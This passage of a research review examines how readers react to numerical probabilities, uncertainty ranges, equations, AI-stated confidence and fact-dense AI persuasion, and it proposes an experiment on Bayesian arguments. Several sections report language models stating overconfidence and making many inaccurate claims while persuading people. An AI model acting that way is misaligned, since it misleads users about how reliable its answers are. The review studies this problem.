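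Readers have some reason to prefer precise estimates when the adviser is a person. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information beyond people's stated confidence. But the extra digits in an explicit probability argument come from multiplication, and readers who realise this may discount them. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision can suggest expertise unless it seems unwarranted.

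Equations can also impress people who can't judge them. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points on average, a small effect of about a fifth of the standard deviation.

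| Field of degree | People | Effect of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as people who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training mattered, but didn't test its effect separately from other differences between the fields.

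Tal and Wansink's *Blinded with science* (2014) also reported that trivial graphs and formulas made people believe more in a product. Dragicevic and Jansen's *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017) describes four failed attempts to replicate this with charts about a drug. The charts seem to have helped people understand how well the drug worked, rather than just impressing them. This doesn't contradict Eriksson, whose equation contained no relevant information, but it shows that numbers can persuade people for a good reason.

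An explicit probability argument uses a valid and relevant formula, but its inputs may be guesses. Mathematical training would help a reader recognise a meaningless equation, but not decide whether to assign the rise in depression a ratio of 2.5 or 1.2. Gelman had the same difficulty with Levin's analysis.

### Whether numbers make decision-makers reckless

Some intelligence officials avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that readers will think the numbers are more scientific than they are. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and on members of the public. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid mission. Some saw probabilities in words, such as "very likely", and others saw the equivalent numbers, such as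 80%. On seven-point scales, they rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

Numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points among 1,458 members of the public, whereas they should have raised it if they created an illusion of rigour. Among 208 officials, support fell by an average of only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Another 199 officials read only one version of the hostage scenario. For them, numbers lowered support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

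Part of this caution may come from how people interpret the word "likely". That version described the chance that the hostages were at the suspected location as either "likely" or 65%. Anyone who takes "likely" to mean 75% would read 65% as a lower chance. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in another version the public was also more cautious when the chance was given as 50% rather than "even".

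Using numbers made participants more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, especially those who were least accurate. The Bayesian prompt had a similar effect on language models, whose answers became more confident but no better informed. The result for readers was more encouraging, but the scenarios gave them separate probabilities and no calculation, and a chain of ratios might create an illusion of rigour that a plain "65%" doesn't.

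### Ranges and trust

A writer can avoid false precision by giving a range, and readers will trust the estimate only slightly less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

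The table combines the four experiments. Effects are in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 means that the average person who saw the range trusted the figure about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who didn't. For the statement in words, the equivalent is the 29th percentile. The result also held for immigration, a contested topic. People with negative attitudes to it trusted migration figures less than others did, but both groups reacted to the uncertainty in the same way.

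In a field experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers rated an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an estimate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people.

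Readers were much less sensitive to the width of the range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled it, they found no clear change in how uncertain the figure seemed, perhaps because readers had nothing to compare the range with. If this applies to probabilities, readers might treat "between 68% and 95%" much like "between 85% and 89%", although only the first range reflects the doubt about the inputs in the social media argument.

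All these figures were official statistics, and nobody knows whether people would react the same way to a range that a language model made up. If they did, both honest writers and partisans with skewed inputs would have little to lose by giving a range.

### What readers think "likely" means

The strongest evidence for using numbers is that people disagree about what words for probability mean. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 people read sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. They gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer of each sentence meant.

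The researchers compared these ranges with the official definitions. "Very unlikely", for example, officially means 5% to 20%. If a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when readers pointed at the phrase, made little difference. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study of climate reports in which people opened such a table only one time in eight.

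In a study of 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) also found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone.

The same problem affects words that describe the strength of evidence. Suppose a prose version of the social media argument starts at 40% and describes each of three findings as "somewhat more likely" if the claim is true. A reader who takes this to mean 1.2 times as likely should end at 54%, and one who takes it to mean three times as likely should end at 95%. Both could agree with every sentence without noticing that they had understood the phrase differently. Stating the ratios would prevent this misunderstanding, even if the ratios were wrong.

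Readers still rely on the prose around a number. *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007) found that people rated forecasts with numbers as more useful than a narrative alone, but that the narrative influenced their perception of the risk more than the numbers did. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) found that people who were good with numbers relied more on the stated probability, while others relied on the story. *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* (2022) reports that people gave somewhat more weight to information in narrative form. A one-sided description of the evidence may therefore mislead many readers more than an inflated ratio would.

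### Confidence in a model's answer

People struggle to tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones, and a longer explanation doesn't help. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct. The questions were hard enough that most participants had to rely on what the model wrote. In one experiment, the answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none.

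The stated confidence and length of an explanation both strongly affected readers' judgements, although longer explanations didn't help readers identify correct answers. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, readers were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which readers couldn't see, were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

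The models in that study are old, but later research on readers supports the same conclusion. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people an AI's prediction and then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make their decisions more accurate. An explicit probability argument is a long explanation that ends with a stated confidence, and both features raised confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

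People rely on stated confidence more in some tasks than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants relied on confidently worded answers to hard trivia questions between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a smaller effect, with people about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI expressed high certainty. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched answers, and the quality of the explanation mattered more. Confidence may matter most when people have little else to go on, as is often the case when they ask a model about an unfamiliar dispute.

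### Learning to discount overconfidence

With enough feedback, people can learn how reliable an AI's stated confidence is. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots and an AI's guess about which colour had more. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could judge the guess only by the AI's stated confidence. Each person judged 50 guesses and found out after each one whether the AI was right.

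One group saw an overconfident AI, whose guesses were more likely to be wrong than right unless its confidence was above about 75%. People accepted 62% of its wrong guesses in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, and their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. A harder version reversed this pattern for another group, so that the AI was usually right when its confidence was low. In that group, 44% of people never learned to judge it well.

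Li and Steyvers also estimated what people believed before they had any feedback. In their model, people adjust the AI's confidence on a scale of log-odds, where 50% is zero:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence

The average starting values were 0.60 for baseline trust and 0.69 for sensitivity. A stated confidence of 87% has log-odds of 1.90, so the perceived accuracy has log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.90 = 1.91, which is also 87%. Someone with these average values would therefore take the social media argument's 87% at face value.

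On a disputed question, that person would have no feedback to correct this starting belief. Users could learn how much to discount the model's confidence from questions whose answers become known, then apply that discount elsewhere. But applying the same discount to every subject wouldn't correct for a model that is well calibrated about elections and biased about minimum wages.

### Fact-dense persuasion

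The largest study of how AI changes people's beliefs suggests that the amount of evidence in a message matters more than clever rhetoric. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The models argued for a given position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no such conversation.

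Each model received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. A basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points. A prompt to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more, and was more effective than storytelling, moral appeals and the other strategies. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the prompts, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

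The claims also became less accurate. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. People therefore received about twice as many accurate claims with the information prompt, but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to the effect once they accounted for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence without separating the good from the bad. If so, an advocate could persuade them with a one-sided list of genuine findings.

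These experiments didn't test probabilities or likelihood ratios, and the information prompt may have changed more than the number of facts. But models that write explicit probability arguments also list findings, so the results give some reason to expect the list itself to be persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues thought that AI might overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce facts so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI is more persuasive than experts.

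### Finding the weak premise

None of this shows whether explicit numbers help readers find the weakest step in an argument. They could draw attention to the wrong step. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, gave 3,193 people problems that contained numbers but needed no arithmetic. Many people calculated anyway, and increasing a problem's numerical demands led to more needless calculation and fewer correct answers.

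Someone reading the social media argument might similarly check that the ratios multiply to 10 and that the answer is 87%, both of which are correct. It would be more useful to ask whether depressed teenagers turn to social media, which would explain why heavy users are more depressed even if social media did them no harm. The calculation leaves out that possibility, as would a sensitivity analysis that only varied the stated ratios.

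Explicit numbers can also help readers check an argument. Because Shermer printed his inputs, readers could find his arithmetic mistake, and the Rootclaim calculations showed how much the results depended on the market cluster. But the people who did this checking already cared about the question. Even the judges in the Rootclaim debate treated their own calculations as a supplement.

None of the experiments described here gave readers the same argument in prose and in Bayesian form. A suitable experiment would start with arguments on perhaps a dozen disputed questions and plant one known flaw in some of them. The flaw might be an inflated ratio, a finding counted twice or an obvious alternative left out. Each reader would see one of four versions:

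- prose without numbers
- the same prose with a final probability
- the full argument with its prior and likelihood ratios
- the full argument with a table showing how the answer changes with the inputs

The researchers would need to make the versions equally long, since longer explanations raise confidence by themselves. They would also need to test the prose beforehand to make sure that readers, on average, took a phrase like "somewhat more likely" to mean the same ratio as the one in the numerical version. Otherwise a difference in belief might only reflect how readers interpreted the words.

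Readers would state their belief before and after reading the argument, rate their trust in the author, and name the step they considered weakest. Some arguments should have no planted flaw, because otherwise a format that made readers suspicious of everything would look successful. If 30% of readers found the flaw in prose and 40% found it with explicit ratios, a study with about 360 readers per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

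Flawed arguments should also change readers' beliefs less than sound ones do. Suppose a sound argument moves readers by 12 points whether it is written in prose or with explicit ratios, while a flawed one moves them by 10 points in prose and 4 with ratios. The ratios would then be helping readers resist bad arguments. If the flawed argument instead moved them by 12 points with ratios, the ratios would be doing harm by making it more persuasive, even if readers said they found the argument clearer.

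The study would benefit from recruiting both people trained in statistics and people who know the subject. If only the subject experts found inflated ratios, publishing the numbers would help in a dispute that attracted such experts, but not a user alone with a chatbot. Another group could see only the 87% and a link to the working, so that the researchers could count how many people opened the link.
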